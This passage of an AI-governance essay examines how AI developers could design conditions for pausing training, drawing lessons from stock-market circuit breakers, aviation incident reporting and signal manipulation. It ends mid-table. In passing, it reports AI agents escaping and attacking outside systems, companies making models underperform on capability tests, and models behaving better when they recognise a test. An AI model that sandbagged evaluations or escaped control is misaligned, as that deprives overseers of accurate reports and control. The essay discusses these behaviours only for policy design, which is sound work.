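Outside evidence reached these trials because someone was in a position to pass it on. The National Cancer Institute funded CARET and had helped to run ATBC, so it could warn the American committee before the Finnish results came out. Fischer told health authorities about his patients, and the FDA had authority over every American trial that used the same technique. AI developers have no common funder, and a developer often most wants to keep secret the details that would show whether its rivals share its problem.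 Even in medicine, the FDA's draft does not provide for passing one company's confidential results to a competitor's committee. A developer that wanted to act on a rival's tests would need an agreement to share them or have to wait until the harm became public.

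## What do stock-market circuit breakers teach about automatic halts?

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move by a preset amount, and everyone knows in advance what the amount is and how long the halt will last. The rule leaves almost nothing to judgment, whereas a data monitoring committee weighs the evidence before it recommends stopping a trial. The American market-wide circuit breaker dates from 1988. By the end of 2020, it had stopped trading on only five days, and regulators had approved new thresholds three times.

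### The American rule step by step

The trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from its closing value the day before (NYSE, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ*, 2024). Suppose the index closed at 5,000 yesterday. If it falls 7%, to 4,650, every US exchange stops trading shares and share options for at least 15 minutes. If it keeps falling after the restart and is down 13%, at 4,350, trading stops for at least another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and must begin between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. The 3:25 cutoff lets the market close normally at 4 p.m. If the index falls 20%, to 4,000, at any time during the trading day, the market closes for the rest of the day.

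Trading restarts with an auction in each share. During the halt, traders can send in new orders and cancel old ones, and the exchange then matches buyers with sellers at a single price. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a person sometimes runs the auction by hand, which can take longer than 15 minutes. On NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, a computer runs it. If the price would fall outside set limits, the computer widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. The 15 minutes are therefore a minimum, and a share doesn't trade again until its auction produces an acceptable price.

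### From Black Monday to the flash crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6%. A presidential commission concluded that the chaos itself had stopped much of the trading and that planned halts would be better than accidental ones. The history since then comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which representatives of the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms.

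| Approved | Falls that stopped trading | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | 1 or 2 hours |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% | 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the fall and the time |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

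Thresholds set in points became too easy to trigger as share prices rose, because the same number of points was a smaller percentage. On 27 October 1997 a 350-point fall in the Dow, by then only 4.5%, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. The market reopened at 3:06, fell another 200 points by 3:30 and closed for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found that the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher.

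The thresholds later proved too high. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. The fall never reached the 10% threshold. Even if it had, trading would have continued, because the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. The 2012 revision lowered the thresholds, shortened the halts and allowed them to start any time until 3:25 p.m.

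### The four halts of March 2020

The revised rule first stopped trading in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The percentages below are changes from the previous day's close.

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12% |
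| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Mechanically, the halts went well. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. About 5,000 options trades went through despite the halts, and the exchanges cancelled them. Buyers and sellers also came back. On the days with early halts, they traded about as many shares in the opening and reopening auctions combined as they had in opening auctions in January, before the crisis.

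It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group thought they had, because quoted prices fluctuated less afterwards. The SEC was more cautious in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rule permanent. It pointed out that three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was almost no earlier trading to compare them with. Prices also usually settle down as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. The SEC called the evidence on volatility inconclusive but saw no sign of harm.

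Outside studies disagree too. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade group, reported favourable results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Returns stabilised, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased after trading resumed, according to the study's abstract, which John Lothian News published. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, although investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey quotes the MIT finance professor Hui Chen, who saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them. Four halts in a single crisis are too few to settle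 the question.

### China's rule lasted four days

China's regulator proposed a circuit breaker in September 2015, after Shanghai's main index fell by more than 40% that summer, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016). A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

The rule took effect on 4 January 2016. The index was down 5% by 1:12 that afternoon, and trading stopped until 1:27 (HKEX, *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement*, 2016). After seven more minutes of trading, it was down 7% (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017). On 7 January the index fell 5% by 9:42 a.m., less than 15 minutes after the opening. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, the loss reached 7% within two minutes, and the market closed for the day at 9:59. The regulator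 suspended the rule that evening.

Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes the regulator's explanation that the rule had a "magnet effect" that drew investors to sell as the index approached a threshold. The regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, and there were other plausible causes. The yuan had just fallen sharply, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

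Analysts blamed the thresholds for being too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). After the short halt at 5%, prices had to fall only two more percentage points to close the market for the day. In the US, the gap between the first short halt and a full-day closure is thirteen points. Chinese share prices also swing more than American ones, so a 5% fall was less unusual in China. An investor who saw trading resume on 7 January had good reason to think the next few minutes might be the last chance to sell that day.

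### Why a halt might attract prices

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, had described the problem two decades earlier. A fund manager who must raise cash by the evening would ordinarily spread her sales over the afternoon to get better prices. But if the index is just short of a threshold, she may sell everything at once, because a halt might prevent her from selling later. When many people do this, there are too few buyers, so the price drops further and a halt becomes more likely.

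In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result without assuming that anyone urgently needs cash. The 2017 version of their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast companies will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares, which is safe enough as long as they can sell when prices fall. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

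Optimists can't sell during a halt, so they can't risk holding shares bought with borrowed money through one. They have to sell those shares before the halt, and only pessimists can buy them. The price when trading halts therefore has to be low enough to attract the pessimists, however little money they have.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the drop can be. Suppose optimists own 90% of the wealth and value a share at $100, while pessimists own 10% and value it at $90. The ordinary price is $99 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90), but it must fall to $90 at closure. If each group owned half the wealth, the price would start at $95 and fall only $5. A halt can therefore disturb the price more when pessimists own less of the wealth. Optimists who expect the drop start selling before the threshold, so volatility rises as the market approaches it.

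In the model, a circuit breaker also does some good by making extremely large daily price ranges rarer. But the model implies that regulators choosing a threshold will underestimate how often the market will fall by 5% if they rely on past prices, because those prices come from a time when nobody was selling to beat a halt.

### Is the magnet effect real?

Chen and colleagues tested their model on 2013–2020 trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts whose prices closely follow the index. As the market got closer to a threshold, volatility and trading rose, and further sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold, as the model predicts. But when the market is close to a 7% fall, very bad news has usually just arrived, and that could produce some of the same pattern without any circuit breaker.

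*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Most of the studies concern limits on single shares, because market-wide halts are rare. Evidence for the effect is stronger for shares than for futures, and a study of US Treasury bond futures found a mild repellent effect, with prices turning back near the limit. One of the more direct observations comes from October 1997, when traders on the New York Stock Exchange cancelled unusually many buy orders in the nine minutes before the index neared the threshold. Sifat and Mohamad think the question remains open, mainly because researchers can rarely observe how the same market would have behaved without a limit.

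Researchers disagree even about the Chinese episode. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold as the index approached the market-wide trigger. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds, where the regulator's account would suggest one.

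The American evidence from 2020 is mostly against the effect. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then turned back. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush. The effect probably depends on the design, and is a serious risk when the threshold is close and the halt long, but a small one when the threshold is remote and the halt brief.

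Changing what triggers a halt might also help. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, the magnet effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of the price level. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, because a large fall may just be the right response to bad news.

### 24 August 2015

US exchanges also pause trading in a single security when its price moves too far from its average over the previous few minutes. They did this 1,278 times on the morning of 24 August 2015, after the market fell sharply at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

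The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can do this only if they have up-to-date prices for the shares in the basket and can trade them. That morning, many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late because of the exchange's own safeguards, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth. Some funds sold at steep discounts to the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told investors' representatives (Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*). Each safeguard was reasonable on its own, but a fund could be trading while the shares it held were not, or the reverse.

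Late openings do not fully explain what happened. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq shares opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Still, the exchanges later adopted changes that Pollackov regards as progress towards a standard way of reopening securities.

Mismatched thresholds caused a similar problem in 2020. S&P 500 futures could fall only 5% in overnight trading, while shares could fall 7% before trading stopped. Futures hit their limit before the market opened on three of the four days with halts. Traders who still wanted to sell had to use something else, and before the opening on halt days, share volume in the largest S&P 500 fund was five to nine times its January level. Panic alone could explain much of that increase, but the futures exchange was concerned enough about the mismatch to change its overnight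 limit to 7%. It also now restarts futures five minutes before shares during a daytime halt, so that traders have some idea of prices when the share auctions begin.

Halting every venue at once does not remove the problem entirely. In Subrahmanyam's model, a halt covers both a main market and a smaller one, but some traders still move to the smaller one before it begins.

### Would AI developers rush to beat a threshold?

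An AI developer could behave like the fund manager. Suppose several developers agree to start no new training runs once any model scores 170 on a public capability index, and the best model so far scores 165. A developer that had planned a large run for the spring might start it in January, before its safeguards were ready. If the resulting model scored 170, the rush would have triggered the halt for all of them, just as early selling can in a market.

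Whether this happens depends on the signal. A capability score usually rises over months, so developers can see the threshold coming, but a serious incident comes with little warning and leaves little time to rush. A developer that promises on its own to pause when a rival's model reaches a certain score might hurry its own work. That would not raise the rival's score, so the feedback that makes the magnet effect dangerous would mostly be missing. No group of developers has adopted a common limit, so all of this is a prediction based on markets, where the evidence is divided.

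A pause that also covers training runs already under way removes the incentive to start runs early. Developers could still try to finish before the threshold is reached, but a training run takes far longer than a sale of shares. A release is easier to bring forward, because a company can cut its final weeks of testing. A public threshold that stops only releases may therefore cause a more harmful rush than one that stops training.

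According to Sifat and Mohamad, Subrahmanyam later suggested letting regulators add some randomness to when they halt trading, so that traders cannot time their orders. Randomness would work badly for a voluntary AI pause, because outsiders who didn't know the trigger could not tell whether the developer had kept its promise. Chen's advice to look for dysfunction seems more useful. A developer nearing a capability limit has a reason to hurry. If it must instead stop when its monitoring fails too many tests, it has a reason to repair the monitoring.

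### Where would the work go?

When one developer stops, some of its customers may move to rivals, much as traders move to whatever is still open. Work can also move within a company. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and a developer could delay a release while its own engineers use the model more heavily. A pause condition should therefore name the related activities that must stop too.

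Stopping too much can also be a mistake, as the halts in fund trading in August 2015 suggest. AI developers use some models to monitor others. If a pause switched off a model that was checking the actions of thousands of agents, and the agents kept running, the company would be less safe than before. It would have to stop the agents too or exempt the monitor from the pause. OpenAI had to make a similar choice in August 2026, when it moved safety research on Astra to more secure systems before other work.

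### Short stops and fixed restarts

American halts have become shorter, from an hour or two in 1988 to 15 minutes, and the industry has accepted them. The advisers to the 2021 Working Group came from firms such as BlackRock and Morgan Stanley, which lose business when trading stops, yet the group recommended making the rule permanent. The SEC received no comments on the proposal. By contrast, regulators changed or withdrew the rules soon after the full-day closures of 1997 and 2016.

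So a developer's executives would probably agree more readily to an automatic two-week stop than to one with no end date. But a market can restart on a timer because the halt only has to give people time to read the news and place orders. On all four days in March 2020, trading resumed while the Covid-19 pandemic continued, and the index then fell further. A timer is less suited to a developer's pause, because a gap in its network won't close by itself in two weeks.

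A fixed period therefore suits a stop meant to find out what happened, while a longer stop needs a test for when to resume. Developers could also restart in stages, as the futures and share markets do. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly required evidence from smaller training runs before its largest one could begin.

Certain large trading firms must also take part in a test of the circuit breaker at least once a year, and exchanges must send the SEC a report within six months of any real halt. Exchanges also review the rule after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped. A developer could practise stopping a training run and restarting it from a saved copy, and could review its pause condition after events that nearly triggered it. Staff would then be more likely to know which jobs to stop in an emergency.

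### Minutes for everyone, weeks for one firm

The two kinds of halt differ most in who has to stop and for how long. When the S&P 500 falls 7%, every US stock exchange stops trading for at least 15 minutes, so no broker can lose a customer to a competitor that is still trading shares. A developer's pause lasts weeks, and unless its rivals have made the same promise, they can keep training and releasing models throughout.

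The success of circuit breakers is weak evidence that a lone developer could withstand an automatic pause. The closest equivalent in finance would be a single exchange closing for two weeks while the others stayed open. American exchanges avoid this by adopting the same thresholds and halting together. They also take the signal from an index that a separate company calculates every trading day, while AI developers have no measure of danger that all of them would accept as a reason to stop.

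## How can the signals be manipulated, and how can a condition withstand it?

The signals an AI developer might act on are much easier to fake than a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which would require someone to sell an enormous number of shares at a loss. These signals are often even easier to hide than to fake.

| Signal | Who gains from a false alarm | Who gains from hiding a real one | How hard it is |
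|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's capability | The rival, if boasting wins customers; a developer that wants an excuse to relax its safeguards | The rival, if a high score brings restrictions; a developer that would have to pause | Boasting is easy until outsiders test the model; hiding is easy until its release |
| An incident | A competitor or opponent of the company blamed | The company responsible, and sometimes an embarrassed victim | Faking takes convincing records; hiding is easy if only the company has them |
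| A government warning | Officials who are quarrelling with a company or favour its competitor | A government that wants faster progress | Easy for the officials in charge, hard for anyone else |
| A panel's finding | Members with ties to a rival, or with fixed views against AI | The developer that chose the panel | Slow, because it takes several members |

### Tuned models on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of an inflated capability score comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model.

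In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The organisers said in a statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and added the version that people could download.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 variants privately before launching Llama 4. Arena had let a few companies test many variants and publish only the best score. In the paper's simulations, picking the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points.

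Part of such a gain can be luck. If ten variants are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will overstate that variant's quality by about 15 points on average. With 27 variants, it will overstate it by about 20. Companies could also train on conversations from the site. In one experiment, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

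LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias from picking the best variant disappears quickly as new votes come in. New votes do correct a score that was high by luck, but a model trained to please voters will keep getting their votes.

The rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model it submits is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ, and keeps pre-release scores marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

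Meta presumably wanted attention and customers and wasn't trying to make anyone pause, but the effect on a pause condition would have been the same as if it had been. A developer that had promised to pause when a rival reached a certain score could have paused unnecessarily, and one with a clause like OpenAI's could have cited the score as a reason to relax its safeguards.

If high scores lead to restrictions, companies will have more reason to understate what their models can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, warns that companies might make models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research. It says auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on such tasks, which should bring out a hidden skill, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to fail. Both methods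 require access that a rival would never get. Private test questions would help prevent inflated scores, since a company can't train on questions it hasn't seen.

### Hidden incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either beforehand or in its next filing. These findings suggest that a developer relying on its rivals' own announcements would miss most of what goes wrong. They don't prove concealment, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and many harms to other people cost the company nothing.

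A US company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the behaviour leads to something like a data breach or a loss for investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). California decided that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A pause condition that used SB 53's definition of an incident would have missed the most serious case of the summer.

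Penalties make hiding more attractive, and aviation provides clear evidence of this. In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to release the contents of safety reports under a freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*. In the Netherlands, prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court after a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because another plane was being towed across the runway. The court punished no one, but controllers then filed half as many incident reports, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

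In 2001 Denmark changed its law to make reporting compulsory, bar the authority from disclosing the reports, and stop prosecutors from using them against the people who had filed them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the resulting rise in flight reports at more than 75%. Air traffic staff also sent in many reports of a kind the authority had not received before. Because the law introduced compulsory reporting and protection together, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the protection. If reporting had stayed at half its old level until 2001, a 75% rise would not quite have restored it.

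Evidence from hospitals points the same way but is weaker. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found that English hospital trusts had slightly lower reporting rates if their staff thought the trust punished people for incidents (a correlation of −0.18), and slightly higher rates if the trust kept reports confidential (0.17). In Mongolia, the authorities penalised hospitals that reported infections, and staff interviewed for *Perceptions of healthcare professionals regarding the main challenges and barriers* believed this had led to dishonest reporting.

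In the English study, hospitals with high reporting rates did not have significantly higher or lower death rates, so a large number of reports may only mean that the staff are honest. A pause condition based on the number of incident reports would penalise a developer for candour. It would be better to judge each incident by how serious it was.

A pause condition tied to outside incidents changes these incentives. If an AI company reports that its agents have escaped, it may have to stop work, but rivals bound by such a condition will have to stop too, so the company loses less ground by being honest. It also has a reason to exaggerate, particularly if it has already stopped and wants its rivals to stop as well.

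AI developers could borrow the Danish idea of protecting people who report problems. The Danish system shielded individuals, and covered only events that had not led to an accident or a formally defined incident. An AI equivalent would protect an engineer who reports a near miss, but would not excuse a company whose agents have attacked someone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also suggests combining reporting with safe harbours (legal protection for those who report), and notes that governments can keep reports confidential. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that aviation keeps its accident investigators separate from both airlines and regulators, because otherwise airlines tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Even so, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial air accidents between 2018 and 2023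 had a published final report.

Someone could also stage an incident, for instance by provoking a rival's model into misbehaving and presenting the result as spontaneous, or by blaming AI for an attack that a person directed. Staging an incident is harder than keeping quiet about a real one, because a convincing fake needs records that agree with the victim's, and the company blamed will probably produce its own records. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in 2026 are unlikely to have been fakes, since both companies admitted them even though doing so did them some harm.

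### Politically timed warnings and captured panels

It can be hard to tell a warning from a punishment, as with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the label did not rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label based on a different rule. The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

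After more than half a year, judges who had examined the evidence still disagreed about whether the government's fear was genuine. A developer with two weeks to respond to a warning won't be able to judge that any better. It can at least ignore labels like this one, which concerned Anthropic's reliability as a military supplier, not whether its models endangered the public.

AI Futures Project points out that a government can't easily use a rule against one company if the rule slows every company equally, whereas separate risk assessments of each company are easier to abuse. By the same logic, a warning about a type of risk should get more automatic weight than a warning that names a single company. The drawback is that some dangers are confined to one company's model.

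Gaining influence over a panel of risk assessors takes longer than issuing a press release. AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure outside assessors, and admits that building an institution that can resist is difficult. It proposes taking a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. But one assessor can shift an average a lot. Suppose four assessors put a risk at 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, and a fifth, who wants a pause for other reasons, says 60%. With equal weights, the average is 20.4%, while the median (the middle estimate) is 11%. Using the median would make the panel harder to manipulate, but would mean ignoring a lone assessor who happens to be right.

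### The developer's own reading

The developer is best placed to manipulate a signal because it doesn't have to deceive anyone else. Its executives can, even in good faith, define the cause of an incident so narrowly that it doesn't apply to the developer's own systems, keep asking experts until one of them is reassuring, or wait for more evidence while training continues.

Outsiders can catch a self-serving reading only if they can see that reading. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, the public had no written judgment to compare with OpenAI's decision to release its latest models.

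### How much is an alarm worth?

Bayes' rule shows how manipulation weakens a signal:

P(danger, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that danger is present in 10% of quarters (three-month periods), and that a signal raises an alarm in 80% of dangerous quarters and 10% of safe ones. In 1,000 quarters, the 100 dangerous ones produce 80 alarms and the 900 safe ones produce 90. So 80 of the 170 alarms are genuine, and the chance of danger when there is an alarm is 47%.

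Suppose manipulation raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. The safe quarters then produce 270 alarms instead of 90, and the chance that an alarm is genuine drops to 80 in 350, or 23%.

The developer could require two such signals to fire before it acts. If the signals are independent, both fire in 64% of dangerous quarters (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of safe ones (0.3 × 0.3). The chance of danger when both fire is 64/(64 + 81), or 44%, which is almost as high as before the manipulation. But the developer would miss 36% of dangerous quarters instead of 20%.

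| What triggers a response | Real dangers missed | Safe quarters with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest signal | 20% | 10% | 47% |
| One manipulated signal | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Both of two manipulated signals | 36% | 9% | 44% |
| Either of two manipulated signals | 4% | 51% | 17% |

How much a second signal helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If a newspaper only repeats what an official has told it, the two signals always occur together and the chance of danger stays at 23%.

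Hiding a danger makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. Without concealment, a quarter with no alarm has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 in 830). If concealment halves the signal's detection rate to 40%, the chance rises to 6.9% (60 in 870).

People who want AI development to continue at full speed could also benefit from setting off false alarms, because developers would learn to ignore the signal.

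### When is a pause worth its cost?

A developer should pause when:

probability of danger × harm × share of the harm that a pause would avert > cost of pausing

"Harm" here means the average loss if the danger is real. Suppose the harm is 100 and the loss from a pause is 5, in whatever unit the developer uses for both. If the pause would avert all of the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%.

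The share averted is usually smaller, because rivals may carry on. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one company pauses and makes its model completely safe, the chance falls to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). The pause averts only about 16% of the harm, so the company needs a 31% chance of danger to justify it (5 / (100 × 0.16)).

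| Situation | Share averted | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only this developer's model is dangerous | 100% | 5% |
| Five similar models, and one developer pauses | 16% | 31% |
| A criminal needs only one model, and four others stay on sale | 2% (assumed) | Never reached |
| Five similar models, and all five developers pause | 100% | 5% |

In the five-company case, the developer should pause after one honest alarm (47%) or two manipulated ones (44%), but not after only one manipulated alarm (23%). Manipulation can therefore prevent a pause even when the danger is real.

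The share could be smaller still if customers moved to a more careless rival, or if the pause only postponed the harm. It would be larger if other companies also paused. Because nobody can measure the share well, a developer may be tempted to manipulate the estimate. An executive who doesn't want to pause can argue that rivals will make the pause pointless, without denying the danger. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem in clauses that let companies match their rivals' safeguards. The developer should therefore write down its estimate of the share before any alarm, and let outsiders criticise it.

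The rule is less helpful for the very worst outcomes. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, even the lone company in the example would have to pause at a 0.3% chance of danger. Danger is present in 10% of quarters, so the company would be far above that level before any alarm. A developer that accepts numbers like these needs stronger permanent safeguards, or shouldn't be running the project at all, however good its alarm is.

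### Defences and what they cost

If a developer pauses only when a second signal confirms the first, it will miss some real dangers. As with government warnings, it can avoid much of this problem by letting one signal start a short pause and requiring a second to extend it.

Suppose the pause that costs 5 lasts ten weeks, so that two weeks cost 1. After a single manipulated alarm, a ten-week pause would avert 3.7 on average (0.23 × 100 × 0.16), which is less than it costs. If the developer instead pauses for two weeks, checks whether the danger is real and extends the pause to ten weeks only if it is, the average cost is 1.9 (1 + 0.23 × 4). With a perfect check, this shorter pause still averts 3.7, so it is worthwhile. The difference leaves some room for the mistakes that real checks make. However, a manipulator could set off one short pause after another. A developer could require new evidence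 before it pauses again in response to a source whose last alarm proved false.

Confidential verification, in which an evaluator reports only whether the condition is met, helps when a rival won't publish its evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) names fear of exposing intellectual property as a cause of under-reporting. It cites as a better model European aviation rules, which remove identifying details from reports and avoid punishing those who file them. Williams and colleagues mention that companies have sometimes cooperated on evaluations, so the idea is plausible. But everyone else has to trust the evaluator, as readers had to trust METR when Anthropic redacted its best evidence. The rival also has to agree to let the evaluator in, and a company with something to hide may refuse, so a refusal shouldn't count as an all-clear.

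Separate thresholds for pausing and resuming work make small manipulations less useful. If a developer pauses when it puts the chance of danger above 31% and resumes as soon as the estimate falls below 31%, a slight change in the evidence can end the pause. If it resumes only below 15%, anyone who wants to end the pause has to change the evidence much more. However, pauses caused by honest mistakes also last longer.

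The developer should also publish an account of each decision, including decisions not to pause. The account would state what the signal was, who confirmed it, how likely the developer thought the danger was and what would have changed the decision. Readers could then see whether the developer always found a reason to continue. Publication has risks. It teaches manipulators what works, and it may deter people from reporting, since the number of Danish reports halved when their contents became public. The account should therefore explain the decision without reproducing what individual reporters said.

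### A model clause

The hypothetical clause below addresses the danger that agents escape and attack outside systems. It combines these defences and fills in all six parts of a pause condition.

| Part | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| Signal | It will act if another developer's agents take control of outside computers without permission |
| Source | It will accept the word of the victim, a national cybersecurity agency, an independent evaluator or the company responsible, if that source has examined the records itself |
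| Threshold | One source starts a pause; a second source, or a similar weakness in the developer's own systems, extends it |
| Action | It will stop training and internal use in which comparable models can run code with internet access, but keep monitoring and safety checks running |
| Duration | The pause lasts 14 days and then lapses unless extended; after 90 days the board may end an extended pause, but must publish its reasons |
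| Resumption rule | An outside evaluator must confirm that the developer doesn't share the weakness, or that its repaired systems stopped all 100 attempts at a similar escape |

The developer would also publish an account of each decision within seven days. The resumption rule applies to extended pauses. If no escape succeeds in 100 independent attempts, the true success rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, although a model might behave better because it recognises the test.

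The clause lets the first pause lapse if only one source has reported an incident and the developer's check finds no weakness, even if the check can't completely rule one out. Otherwise vague fake reports would be the most effective, since nobody can prove the absence of a weakness that the source has barely described. Once a second source confirms the incident, the burden of proof shifts to the developer.

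The attack on Hugging Face was a genuine signal, so it can be used to test the clause. If a rival of OpenAI had adopted the clause by July 2026, it would have had to extend its pause, because two sources, Hugging Face and OpenAI, confirmed the attack. It would then have had to search its own systems. If it had found incidents of its own, as Anthropic did, it could not have resumed the affected work until an evaluator had tested the repairs. But the clause would not have triggered a pause in May or June, when only OpenAI could see its agents misbehaving.

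Suppose an anonymous account posts fake records that seem to show a rival's agents seizing a hospital's servers, and several newspapers repeat the story. None of them is an accepted source, so the developer makes enquiries but does not pause. Now suppose a more determined faker plants the records in the hospital's own systems, and the hospital examines them and confirms the attack in good faith. The developer then pauses for 14 days. During that time, the cybersecurity agency examines the servers and finds that a person ran the attack, no second source comes forward, and the developer finds no weakness of its own, so the pause lapses. If the faker had fooled the agency as well, the pause would have lasted longer, but a developer with sound systems could still have ended it by passing the evaluator's test.

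## Do such conditions help developers slow down together?

A developer that adopts the model clause on its own may stop for months while its competitors keep training. If several developers adopted it, one escape could stop all of them at about the same time. Whether developers would adopt the clause and keep to it depends largely on what each expects the others to do.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause training or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both profit and safety.

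| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
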